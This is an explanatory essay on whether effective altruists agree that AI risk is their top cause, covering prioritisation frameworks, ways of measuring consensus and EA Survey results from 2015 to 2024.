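# Is there a consensus that AI is the top existential priority, and how could one tell?

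## What does the claim that AI is the top priority assert?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and to act on them. They sort problems into broad cause areas that people can give money or work to. The main ones are global health and poverty, animal welfare, and the prevention of global catastrophes, which covers risks from pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. People in and around the movement often say its members now agree that AI is the most important problem.

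On 7 August 2022, Olivia Addy wrote in an EA Forum post, *Why does no one care about AI?*, that it was "pretty much generally agreed upon" among effective altruists that unaligned AGI is the most pressing problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can, and it is unaligned if its goals conflict with human interests. In support, Addy cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the existential risk from unaligned AGI at one in ten over the next century, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good and had AI at the top of its list of priorities. She asked why hardly anyone outside effective altruism seemed worried.

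Several commenters disputed the premise. Lukas Trötzmüller, who wrote *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022), replied that he knew plenty of effective altruists who did not agree. Another commenter pointed out that global poverty, not AI, had come first in the movement's own 2020 survey. A third objected that calling AI the most pressing problem requires showing that work on it does more good, for the same effort, than work on any other existential risk or on broad improvements such as better decision-making in institutions. The reply was that AI makes up most of the existential risk in Ord's estimates. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, which was about where effort does the most good rather than where the danger is greatest. Two days later the objector edited the comment to make clear which of the two was at issue.

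### How effective altruists compare causes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Many effective altruists give such risks special weight because of longtermism, the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority, or the most important one. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* illustrates the reasoning by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse for someone who counts only people alive today, but vastly worse for someone who also counts the generations that would have followed.

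To compare causes, effective altruists commonly use three factors: scale, neglectedness and tractability (80,000 Hours calls the last one solvability). *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a thesis chapter posted on the Forum, treats this as the movement's usual method. In the informal version one asks how big the problem is, how few people and dollars are already at work on it, and how easily more of them would make progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a stricter version, in which the three factors multiply to the quantity a donor wants to know:

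good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second solvability and the third neglectedness. The middle terms cancel, so the formula is an identity. Its practical effect comes from the third bracket, because a million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends ten million a year but a 0.1% increase for one that spends a billion. If a problem is ten times larger than another but already gets ten times the money, and the two are equally solvable, the next dollar does the same good in either place. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that extra resources do less in a well-funded field because people take the best opportunities first, leaving less for later arrivals to do. It also defines the most "pressing" problem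 as the one where an extra year of work has the greatest impact, which is narrower than the word's ordinary meaning.

80,000 Hours bases its case for prioritising AI mainly on scale and neglectedness. It thinks AI could cause problems as severe as human extinction, perhaps soon, and counts fewer than 10,000 people worldwide working to reduce the risks. Its case is weakest on solvability, which it says is usually the hardest factor to score and is a judgement call for problems that need new techniques.

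*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Forum, accepts parts of the framework but argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones. For example, "combating malaria" will look better than "global health", and a motivated person can raise or lower a problem's rank by changing how it is defined. This matters for AI because "AI" can refer to a single problem or to several.

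### How AI became a cause

MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) dates the movement to the late 2000s. According to the EA Forum's topic page *History of effective altruism*, it drew on development economists who used randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes work, and on the rationality community, which grew up around a set of group blogs. The founders of 80,000 Hours started with global poverty. They recall learning in 2009 that the world's poorest people were about twenty times worse off than someone on the American poverty line, and concluding that a donor could do a hundred times as much good abroad as at home. They then looked for problems that were even bigger and more neglected, which led them to factory farming, then to future generations, and from there to existential risks.

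Organisations tend to tidy up their own histories, but William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described the same path in 2012. He wrote that newcomers usually arrived worried about poverty or the treatment of animals, and that the case for reducing existential risk often won them over later. The source for his remark is a hostile 2024 Techdirt article, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, whose title gives its view of the shift. Whether or not that charge is fair, concern about AI was present early. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, poverty was the most popular cause among 813 self-described members, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, came fourth among charities, according to another *History of effective altruism* on the Forum. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, drew more members towards AI safety, the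 work meant to reduce AI risk.

80,000 Hours put AI at the top in 2016. EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that, under its baseline assumptions, the organisation rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. It also offered a quiz that let readers change those assumptions. In 2025 it judged that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, and *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* announced that its new effort would go to that transition. *80 000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, by a newcomer to the movement, calls the decision possibly justified but criticises how little say members had in it. The organisation also widened what it meant by AI risk that year. Its earlier profile had mostly concerned AI systems with goals at odds with human interests, and *Updates to our list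 of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added problems that had come into view as the technology advanced. The list now puts misaligned AI first and the use of AI to seize political power second, with pandemics after them, so two people who both say "AI first" may have different problems in mind.

### Three claims and two comparison sets

"AI is the top priority" can assert at least three things. The largest-risk claim is that AI is more likely than any other hazard to cause an existential catastrophe. The next-dollar claim is that additional money or work would do the most good if spent on AI risk. The largest-share claim is that AI risk should receive more resources in total than any other cause. Each claim can be about existential risks only or about all causes, including poverty and animal welfare, which makes six possible statements.

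| | Among existential risks only | Among all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest-risk claim | AI is likelier than pandemics, nuclear war or any other hazard to cause an existential catastrophe. | The expected harm from AI is greater than the harm from any other problem, including poverty and factory farming. |
| Next-dollar claim | Someone who wants to reduce existential risk does most good with the next dollar or year of work on AI. | The next dollar or year of work does more good on AI than on anything else at all. |
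| Largest-share claim | AI should get the largest part of what people spend on existential risks. | AI should get more than any other cause. |

Malaria is not an extinction risk, so it can be compared with AI only by the amount of harm. That is why the largest-risk claim needs the longer wording in the right-hand column.

Addy relies on two different kinds of claim, and either could be right even if the other were wrong. Ord's one in ten is an estimate of risk. The 80,000 Hours list ranks problems by where one more person would do the most good, given how society already divides its effort.

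Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity this century and a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic does. She therefore accepts the largest-risk claim. Suppose also that AI safety groups have money but cannot find people to hire, while a programme to stockpile protective masks has staff but needs money. She guesses that another million dollars would remove one part in 100,000 of the AI risk or one part in 10,000 of the pandemic risk. The million would then lower the chance of extinction by one in a million if spent on AI and by two in a million if spent on masks, so she gives it to the mask programme. The figures are invented, but a real donor could reason this way. She might well urge a friend with a machine learning degree to work on AI, because that field is short of people. She would then be rejecting the next-dollar claim for money while accepting it for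 work.

The largest-share claim also differs from the next-dollar claim. Someone may think AI safety is so underfunded that the next dollar should go there, and also think that the field would run out of good uses for money long before its funding matched that of global health. 80,000 Hours describes its ranking in terms of a "world portfolio", the ideal division of all resources, and looks for the problems that are furthest below their ideal level. It says that its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed it, and that the world would not function if everyone worked on preventing an AI takeover. A largest-share claim also does not specify whose resources it covers. A person can want AI to have the largest share of one foundation's budget but strongly oppose giving it the largest share of a national government's.

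Moving from the left column to the right brings in questions of value. Whether AI or a pandemic is more likely to end civilisation is mostly a question of fact, though a hard one. Comparing either with malaria means weighing children who will die this year against a small change in the odds that future generations exist. 80,000 Hours lists the beliefs that most affect its ranking: that AGI will be transformative and may come very soon, that existential and catastrophic risks deserve priority because of their scale, that future generations matter, and that uncertain bets are acceptable. Without these beliefs, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would rank higher. But it adds that someone who cared only about people alive today, and still expected transformative AGI by 2030, might plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top, because both threaten people now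 living.

Some writers state the restriction. In *Longtermists Should Work on AI*, published on the same day as Addy's post, simeon_c and Amber Dawn (2022) addressed only readers who already believed that most moral value lies in the future. They said their argument depended most on how the danger from biology compares with the danger from AI. Their claim belongs in the left column, and a reader who works on malaria can accept it without changing their work.

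Trötzmüller asked effective altruists separately whether general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction and whether AI safety was overrated as a cause within the movement. He interviewed only people who said no to the first question or yes to the second, so someone could qualify as a sceptic while granting that AI might kill everyone. He found 22 such people by advertising for them. The interviews therefore show that dissenters exist, some of them working with AI professionally, but don't show how common they are.

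### Whose agreement

A claim of consensus also has to be about a particular group, and three groups are relevant here. The first is the movement's members, from people who occasionally read the Forum to people who have built careers around its ideas. The second is its leaders and funders, including the people who run its organisations and those who decide on grants at bodies such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest funder associated with the movement. The third is outside experts, chiefly AI researchers and professional or practised forecasters, most of whom are independent of the movement.

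Addy's post made a claim about the EA community, but the evidence she cited was a prominent philosopher and a prominent organisation. That is evidence about leaders, and members need not agree with them, as the unease over the 2025 decision shows. The commenters then argued about whether machine-learning researchers take the danger seriously, which would not settle what effective altruists believe.

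The evidence is similarly patchy across the six statements. Polls that ask members to rate causes usually cover all causes, but only the wording of the question can show whether a high rating for AI concerns the next dollar or the largest share. Grant totals show how a funder divided its money in the past, but they are a poor guide to where it thinks the next dollar should go. A funder convinced that AI is the top priority may still have spent more on malaria nets because the nets were available to buy. An AI researcher's estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction shows whether the researcher considers AI the largest risk only when compared with the same person's estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Forecasters who estimate several hazards side by side provide that comparison, but only for existential risks, and their estimates don't show where a dollar would reduce those risks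 most.

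## What counts as consensus, and how is agreement measured?

Even when a survey asks the right people the right question, someone still has to decide how much agreement counts as a consensus. Martínez-Panero's *Consensus Perspectives* quotes a dictionary that defines consensus both as "general agreement, unanimity" and as the judgement reached by most of those concerned. Depending on the definition, a consensus could require everyone to agree or only 51%.

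Other words are more exact than "consensus". A cause has a plurality if more people choose it than choose any other, and a majority if more than half choose it. A supermajority is a higher share that a researcher sets beforehand, often 75%. Near-unanimity means almost everyone agrees, say 95% or more. If 40% of a group chose AI, 35% global health and 25% animal welfare, AI would have a plurality. One could fairly call it the dominant view, since it may well also set the group's agenda. But most of the group chose something else, so it would be odd to call it a consensus.

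Consensus also depends on what the minority thinks. Someone who ranks AI a close second can accept a decision to put it first, but someone who thinks spending on AI risk would achieve nothing cannot, and the percentage in favour doesn't distinguish between them.

### Thresholds in medicine and science

Where good evidence is scarce, medical researchers often base clinical guidelines on expert opinion, so they have had to quantify consensus. Many use the Delphi method, which *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* describes as a series of questionnaires. After each round, the organisers show the experts an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and the experts may change their own. The rounds continue until the answers settle.

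Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014), in *Defining consensus*, took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. The researchers who ran these studies claimed to assess consensus in 98 of them, but they defined it in only 72 and set the definition in advance in only 64. The most common definition was a percentage of agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. This median reflects the thresholds researchers chose, but it doesn't justify choosing 75%.

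Other researchers have set different thresholds. *A Delphi-method-based consensus guideline for definition of treatment-resistant depression for clinical trials* grades agreement instead of using a single cut-off: 95% or more is strong consensus, 61% to 94% is moderate, and 51% to 60% is weak. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a project to write a reporting guideline, kept an item only if at least 75% of respondents gave it a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. If a 5 had also counted as agreement, more items could have passed at the same 75%, so a threshold depends on which answers count as agreement as well as the share of people who must give them.

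*Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics* reproduces a checklist that calls for researchers to set the criterion for consensus before they start, including the threshold at which the rounds end. Setting the threshold in advance lets the organisers know when to stop and prevents them from picking whichever one the votes happen to clear. Comparing Delphi percentages with ordinary polls needs some care, because the experts have seen each other's answers and had a chance to move towards them, whereas most survey respondents answer once and alone.

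The philosopher Peter Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, set a higher bar for a different purpose, which was to recognise scientific claims that will never be overturned. His test requires that at least 95% of the relevant scientists would call the claim a scientific fact, and that their community is large, international and diverse. He justifies the test by saying that no claim that met these conditions has ever turned out wrong. He also calls it the best available substitute for analysing all the evidence oneself, which would take decades.

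The history of continental drift shows why the condition about diversity matters. In the mid-twentieth century, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss the theory as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. A poll of American geologists alone might have shown strong agreement on a view that geologists have since abandoned.

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) later tried to measure such agreement in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. They had contacts at 30 institutions in 12 countries email 20,085 scientists the statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, only 93.2% agreed. Ignorance of medicine doesn't explain the shortfall, since 93.5% of physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents think nothing in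 science is beyond reasonable doubt, some like being contrary, and some may have leaned towards "strongly disagree" because it was listed first. One participant said that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it.

Agreement in the survey was 95.2% halfway through but fell below 95% after a reminder email, so the survey would have passed a 95% test if it had closed two weeks earlier. A difference of a few points around a threshold therefore means little, and 95% is an unreasonably high threshold for an ordinary opinion poll, even about something as well established as the cause of COVID-19.

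### Three groups with the same average

Surveys often report an average rating, which can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose three groups of 100 people rate AI from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority).

| Group | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Share answering "top priority" | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people answer 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
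| B | 50 answer 3, 50 answer 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 0.585 |
| C | 75 answer 5, 25 answer 1 | 4 | 1.73 | 75% | 0.189 |

The headline "Group rates AI 4 out of 5" could describe any of these groups. In group A, everyone thinks AI deserves a lot, but nobody thinks it should come first. In group C, three quarters would put AI first and the rest would give it nothing.

The standard deviation is the usual measure of how far answers lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, which is 4 for group C. The 75 people who answered 5 are one point away and the 25 who answered 1 are three points away, so the average squared distance is (75 × 1² + 25 × 3²) ÷ 100 = 3, and the standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73.

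The last column comes from a measure built for scales like this one. Tastle and Wierman (2005), in *An objective measure of consensus*, wanted a score from 0 to 1 that would let the person leading a discussion see how near a group was to agreeing. Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, give the formula:

Cns = 1 + Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 − |Xᵢ − μ| ÷ d)

Here Xᵢ is a point on the scale, pᵢ is the share of people who chose it, μ is the group's mean, and d is the width of the scale, which is 4 for a scale from 1 to 5. For each point one expresses its distance from the mean as a fraction of the width, subtracts that from 1, takes the logarithm to base 2 and multiplies by the share of people there. The logarithm is 0 at the mean and falls faster and faster as the distance grows, so a few people far away can lower the score more than many people nearby. For the three groups:

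- Group A: 1 + 1 × log₂(1) = 1
- Group B: 1 + 0.5 × log₂(0.75) + 0.5 × log₂(0.75) = 1 − 0.415 = 0.585
- Group C: 1 + 0.75 × log₂(0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25) = 1 − 0.311 − 0.5 = 0.189

Group C has the supermajority and by far the lowest score. Its 25 dissenters lower the score more than its 75 enthusiasts do, because they are three points from the mean instead of one. No group with a mean of 4 could be more divided. Division is greatest when every answer is a 1 or a 5, and those answers average 4 only when there are three 5s for every 1, as in group C. People spread evenly over all five points would score 0.43. A group split evenly between the two ends would score 0, which matches R Documentation's *dissent*, where the mirror-image measure of disagreement gives that split its maximum of 1.

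This verdict depends on counting the distance between answers. Two people picked at random from the same group give the same answer about 62% of the time in group C and only about half the time in group B. Shannon entropy, an older measure of spread, also makes group C the less divided, at 0.81 against 1. Tastle and Tastle object that entropy does not reflect the order of the points on the scale. If group C's 25 dissenters had answered 4 instead of 1, they would nearly agree with the majority, yet the entropy would be the same. The consensus score would rise from 0.189 to 0.855. The share calling AI the top priority would be 75% in both cases, so a supermajority is compatible with both near-agreement and a sharp split.

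The score measures whether people agree but not what they agree on, so a group that unanimously rated AI 1 would also get an agreement score of 1. Tastle, Russell and Wierman (2008), in *A New Measure to Analyze Student Performance Using the Likert Scale*, therefore pair it with the mean. They also point out that such rating scales only rank answers, while the formula treats every step as equal. For many people, the step from "no resources" to "some" may be much bigger than the step from 4 to 5.

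Tastle and Tastle offer a variant that measures distance from a fixed answer instead of the mean and doubles the width of the scale. With "top priority" as the fixed answer, groups A, B and C score 0.81, 0.79 and 0.75. The variant mixes how highly people rate AI with how much they differ, and here the scores barely differ between groups. Where a survey publishes the full distribution of answers, that distribution is more informative than any of these numbers.

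### What different questions reveal

Ratings show how strongly respondents feel about each cause, but a respondent can call AI, pandemics and malaria all top priorities. The cause with the higher average rating also may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose 60 people rate global health 4 and AI 3, while another 40 rate AI 5 and global health 1. AI has the higher average, 3.8 to 2.8, yet 60 of the 100 prefer global health. Readers need the individual answers to see this, because averages don't show which cause each person rated higher.

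Asking people for a single top cause forces a choice but doesn't record how they rank the rest. Take again the group in which 40% choose AI, 35% global health and 25% animal welfare. If the people who chose animal welfare all prefer global health to AI, then 60% of the group prefers global health to AI. AI could also come last on top choices and still beat both rivals in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose 40% choose global health, 35% animal welfare and 25% AI, and everyone who did not choose AI puts it second. Then 60% prefer AI to global health, and 65% prefer it to animal welfare. Unless a cause's share is above 50%, top choices alone can't show whether a majority prefers it to each rival.

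The direct way to find out whether a group puts AI first is to ask its members to choose between pairs of causes, such as AI and global health. This takes many questions, since ten causes make 45 pairs, and the answers may not produce a winner. With three camps of similar size, one majority can prefer AI to global health, another global health to animal welfare, and a third animal welfare to AI, so the group has no top priority even though each member does.

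A budget question asks people to divide a fixed number of points, such as 100, among causes. It is the closest match to the largest-share claim, and it makes trade-offs visible because every point given to AI is taken from another cause. Averages can still mislead. If 30 people give AI all 100 points and 70 people each give AI 10, global health 45 and animal welfare 45, AI gets the largest share of the pooled budget, 37%, even though 70% of people gave it the fewest points.

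Asking people how they would divide a budget doesn't test whether they think the next dollar should go to AI unless the question includes what each cause already receives. Someone who thinks AI should get 30% of the total but believes it already gets 40% would send the next dollar elsewhere.

### Counting climate papers

The best-known measurements of expert agreement come from climate science, where some researchers counted papers instead of polling people. Naomi Oreskes, in *Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), examined 928 abstracts published between 1993 and 2003. Of these, 75% accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans are warming the climate. The other 25% dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position. None of the 928 disagreed.

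Cook and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from the website Skeptical Science read 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 without seeing who wrote them. Two people rated each abstract on whether it endorsed human-caused warming. They disagreed about a third of the time, and a third person settled the cases they couldn't resolve. In the final count, 32.6% of abstracts endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. The famous 97% leaves out the last group and counts 3,896 endorsements among the remaining 4,014 abstracts.

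Whether that is fair depends on why two thirds of the abstracts took no position. Cook and colleagues argued that scientists don't restate what their field considers settled. To check this, they emailed 8,547 authors, asked them to rate their own papers, and received ratings for 2,142 papers. Of the papers whose abstracts had taken no position, the authors rated 53.8% as endorsing human-caused warming. Among all self-rated papers with a position, 97.2% endorsed it. Only 14% of the authors replied, but their ratings suggest that many of the abstracts that took no position were written by scientists who agreed.

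The rules for classifying abstracts also made a large difference. Oreskes had assumed that papers on the effects of climate change, or on ways to cut emissions, accepted that humans were causing it. Cook and colleagues did not assume this. In their count of 894 abstracts from her period and search phrase, 28% endorsed the human cause, compared with 75% in hers. Neither count found any abstracts that rejected it.

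Critics also attacked the definition. Cook and colleagues had introduced the consensus as the view that humans very likely cause *most* of the recent warming, but many of the abstracts they counted said only that humans contribute. A critique that Ikon London Magazine reposted claims that 64 abstracts, 0.5% of the sample, endorsed the stronger statement, and that only 41 of those really did. Skeptical Science replied that the team had used the broader definition on purpose, because the public doubted even that humans were causing warming, and that the data had separate categories for the stronger one.

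The critics had a point about the wording, but their percentage is misleading. Most abstracts don't put a figure on the human share of warming, and dividing by all 11,944 counts them as failing to endorse the statement. A fairer test of the stronger statement would compare the abstracts that attribute more than half of the warming to humans with those that attribute less than half. Still, the same data set produced 97%, 33% and 0.5%, depending on the claim and on how abstracts that didn't address it were counted.

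### Polling economists

The University of Chicago's business school instead asked a fixed panel. According to the Chicago Maroon, it chose leading economists from seven top departments for their expertise in public policy and their geographic and political diversity. Panellists respond to a statement with "strongly agree", "agree", "uncertain", "disagree", "strongly disagree" or "no opinion". The blog Adam Smith, Esq. explains that "uncertain" means a panellist knows the subject and finds the evidence ambiguous, while "no opinion" means the panellist doesn't feel qualified. Panellists also rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

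Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed a panel of economists' answers to 80 questions. They called it consensus when nobody took the opposite side, however many were uncertain. By this definition, the panel had a consensus on the statement that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least 1% in 2012, with 41% uncertain, 37% disagreeing and 17% strongly disagreeing. Only 6% of all answers contradicted the panel's prevailing view, but the figure was 30% when Gordon and Dahl sorted answers into agree, disagree and uncertain and counted any departure from the most common answer. They still concluded that the panel largely agreed, especially on questions economists had published a lot about, and they found no sign of rival camps.

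The Chicago panel also publishes results weighted by confidence, so an answer given with a confidence of 8 counts twice as much as one given with a 4. Weighting makes little difference when everyone is on the same side. When the panel was asked whether a return to the gold standard would make things better for the average American, nobody agreed or was uncertain, and 66% strongly disagreed after weighting, according to *So, where do economists agree?* (2012). Dawn puts disagreement at 93% of panellists, presumably because the rest gave no opinion.

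Weighting votes by confidence can reverse the result on a contested question. If 60 people say yes with a confidence of 4 and 40 say no with a confidence of 9, the weighted vote is 240 to 360, and a 60% majority becomes a 40% minority. That might be right if the more confident people knew more. Gordon and Dahl found that specialists were about 0.7 points more confident than others, and that confidence was a little over a point higher on questions with a large literature. But economists with doctorates from Chicago were 1.5 points more confident than those from Berkeley, and men were 0.3 points more confident than women, so the weights partly reflect temperament and training.

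### From facts to priorities

A measure of consensus on AI should follow these precedents in defining the claim before counting, stating what counts as agreement, and reporting how it treated people who gave no answer. But it can't rely on counting papers. Climate researchers who write about warming usually have a view of its cause, even if they don't state it. Malaria researchers have no reason to write about whether AI matters more than malaria, so their silence about AI is neither agreement nor dissent. People who publish on AI risk, meanwhile, have mostly decided already that it deserves attention.

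The Chicago panel is a closer model, since it asks named people a precise question. But its questions are mostly about what a policy will do, and economists often have data on similar policies, whereas there are no past transitions to advanced AI to study. The panel can also keep most value judgements out of its wording, which is impossible when the question is whether AI should take priority over malaria.

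People may therefore agree on every fact and still choose different causes. They may also choose the same cause while agreeing on little else. For example, one person may choose AI out of concern for the distant future, and another because they expect a disaster within ten years. If the second person came to think AGI was a century away, the two would no longer choose the same cause.

A good survey would ask separately about the probability of catastrophe, what extra money or work could do about it, and how much future people matter, and only then ask where the next dollar should go. The answers would show where any disagreement lies. Confidence ratings make sense for the first two questions. It is much less clear what a confidence of 9 out of 10 would mean for the question of how much future people matter, or why it should make someone's answer count for more.

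A fair standard for saying, in the everyday sense, that a group agrees AI comes first would be that about 75% of its members put it first when they have to choose, and few of the rest think it deserves little or nothing. Vickers's 95% threshold doesn't suit this question because he chose it to identify permanent facts, and a priority can properly change when funding shifts or values differ. Whether agreement on such a question is any evidence of being right is a separate matter. Group C meets the first condition but not the second. Group A fails the first because nobody in it would put AI at the top, though everyone thinks it deserves a lot of resources.

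## What have the large surveys of effective altruists found?

The main evidence on what members think is the EA Survey, an open questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. According to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Survey*, Rethink Charity started it in 2014, and the think tank Rethink Priorities now runs it. The page calls it annual, but there was no full survey in 2016, 2021 or 2023. Rethink Priorities' *2024 version of the EA Survey*, an appeal for donations, suggests the series is fragile, as one fund had offered to pay half the cost of the 2024 wave and wanted others to contribute.

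The survey team publishes a link and asks people to answer and pass it on, because there is no list of members to sample from. *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with it, "however loosely". The main part took about ten minutes, and people who had taken the 2022 survey could have some of their old answers filled in. One respondent drawn at random would win $1,000 to give to charity. In the comments, a group organiser asked for the closing date to plan how to get members to take part.

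The respondents are people who came across the link and chose to answer. A margin of error wouldn't capture any bias this causes, because it only measures chance variation in random sampling. The team says it can't judge how representative the respondents are, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole movement, but it suspects less engaged people are less likely to answer.

The number of respondents also varies from wave to wave. In 2024, 2,078 people took part, about 40% fewer than in 2022. The table counts only those who answered the question about gender, a figure that is available for every wave and slightly lower than the total.

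| Wave | Answered the gender question | How AI risk compared with global poverty |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,911 | Poverty clearly first |
| 2017 | 1,160 | Poverty first |
| 2018 | 2,651 | Poverty first |
| 2019 | 2,111 | Poverty first; AI third by number of top ratings, behind climate change |
| 2020 | 1,621 | Poverty first; AI level with research on cause prioritisation in second place |
| 2022 | 3,245 | Level |
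| 2024 | 1,916 | Level on average rating; AI has more top ratings |

### The question about resources

Since 2015, respondents have rated each cause separately on the same five-point scale. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* lists the possible answers, which amount to:

1. The cause should get nothing.
2. It isn't a priority, though it should get something.
3. It "deserves significant resources", though not as much as the leading causes.
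4. It should be "a near-top priority".
5. It should be "the top priority".

The lower three answers are about resources and the upper two are about priority, so the scale comes closest to testing the claim that AI should get the largest share. It doesn't test the claim about the next dollar, because the question leaves out what each cause already receives.

Respondents can also call more than one cause "the top priority". In 2019 the instructions were to choose only one, but the form accepted more. Of the 1,687 people who gave at least one top rating, 278 gave two or more. Rethink Priorities considered this acceptable because a person can reasonably hold several top priorities. Another 346 people rated at least one cause but called none the top priority. The share of people who rate AI top is therefore not the share who would choose it if they could choose only one cause.

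### How AI caught up with global poverty

In 2019, 62% of respondents rated global poverty a top or near-top priority. The figure for AI was between 44% and 49%. Global poverty also received the most top ratings, followed by climate change, then AI. When Rethink Priorities merged AI with biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, the combined category still came second to poverty.

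Almost all the same people also had to pick a single broad area from global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work such as building the movement, the long-term future together with catastrophic and existential risks, or something else. The long-term future came first, with 40.8% of 2,024 answers. It attracted 85% of the people who had rated AI top, but also 46% of those who had rated climate change top and 35% of those who had rated research on cause prioritisation top. Global poverty kept 87% of its own supporters but gained fewer people from other causes. The 2019 questionnaire therefore supports both the claim that effective altruists put global poverty first and the claim that they put the long-term future first. Neither result shows that they put AI first, since the long-term option covered every existential risk.

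In the 2020 EA Survey, global poverty still had a significantly higher average rating than any other cause, but its lead was gone by 2022, when about 3,000 people rated the causes. The survey team also compared each 2022 respondent's ratings of AI and global poverty, scoring 1 if AI was rated higher, 0.5 if the two were equal, and 0 if AI was lower. The average score was about 0.5, so roughly as many people rated AI above poverty as below it. This is the closest the EA Survey has come to a direct vote between the two, although people who rated them equally might still have had a favourite.

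In the 2022 survey, 63.6% of respondents gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause, which could be AI, biosecurity, nuclear security or another existential risk. But many of them rated a "neartermist" cause, such as global poverty or mental health, just as high. Only 37.6% gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause and not to a neartermist one, while 21% did the reverse.

AI's average rating has kept rising since then. Animal welfare is the only other cause whose average rating rose between 2022 and 2024, so AI's rise doesn't just reflect a general increase in ratings. Ballan writes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 results, that ratings of most causes peaked around 2020. That date looks too early for nuclear security at least, since its rating rose substantially between 2020 and 2022.

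Global poverty's average rating has fallen since 2015, but most of AI's recent gain doesn't seem to have come at its expense. In 2024, about 70% of respondents rated each cause at least near-top, up more than 20 points since 2019 for AI and about 8 for global poverty. Part of global poverty's rise may be due to its label, which was "global poverty" in 2020 but "global health and poverty" in the 2024 results. The longer name could appeal to people who care about malaria or vaccines but don't think of them as poverty issues.

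The list of causes has changed as well. The 2014 survey offered only two answers for each cause, so its results can't be compared with later ratings. In 2015 and 2017 the list included politics and a general category for the far future apart from AI. The team added biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks as separate causes in 2018, so someone worried about pandemics in 2017 couldn't rate them separately. In 2020 it added movement building and broad longtermism, and dropped improving rationality and decision-making. AI and global poverty appeared every time, but how people rate a cause may depend on what else is on the list.

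A bigger difficulty is that each wave reaches different people. The team can track respondents who log in or leave an email address, but about 77% of those it could have tracked from 2022 don't appear in the 2024 data. Some may have left the movement, while others may have ignored the survey or answered without identifying themselves. Either way, the rise in support for AI between those two waves is mostly a difference between two sets of people. It could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if people who cared about AI joined or kept answering while others stopped.

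### The 2024 ratings

The 2024 survey is the latest. According to David Moss, who leads the survey team, it launched on 9 December 2024 and its results on causes came out on 4 December 2025. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey. Rethink Priorities posted about other work in 2026, but not about a new EA Survey.

The answers are therefore nearly two years old, and the movement's situation has changed. The Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report from November, describes a movement that is growing again after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of its best-known figures. It also describes attacks from the Trump administration and others over the movement's links to warnings about AI. New members may have joined because of AI, and the publicity may have changed existing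 members' minds, but no survey shows whether either has happened.

About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024. In the table, figures marked "about" are approximate or come from subtracting one published figure from another.

| Cause | Top priority | Near-top priority | At least near-top |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 40% | about 70% |
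| Biosecurity | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 34% | about 55% |
| Mental health | 5% | 14% | 19% |

The top ratings in this table add up to 106%, even without climate change, nuclear security and the rest of the list, so some respondents must have given more than one cause the top rating. Ballan writes that respondents were slightly more likely to select AI as "the single top cause", but the 35% includes everyone who gave AI the top rating, whether or not they gave it to another cause too.

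AI received more top ratings than any other cause. People who rated both AI and global health top add equally to each total, so they don't affect AI's lead over global health. The people who rated only AI top outnumbered those who rated only global health top by about 5% of respondents, or roughly 90 people. That is more than chance would usually produce in a random sample of this size, but this wasn't a random sample, and a modest change in who answered could have erased the lead. The two causes have level average ratings because global health received more near-top ratings.

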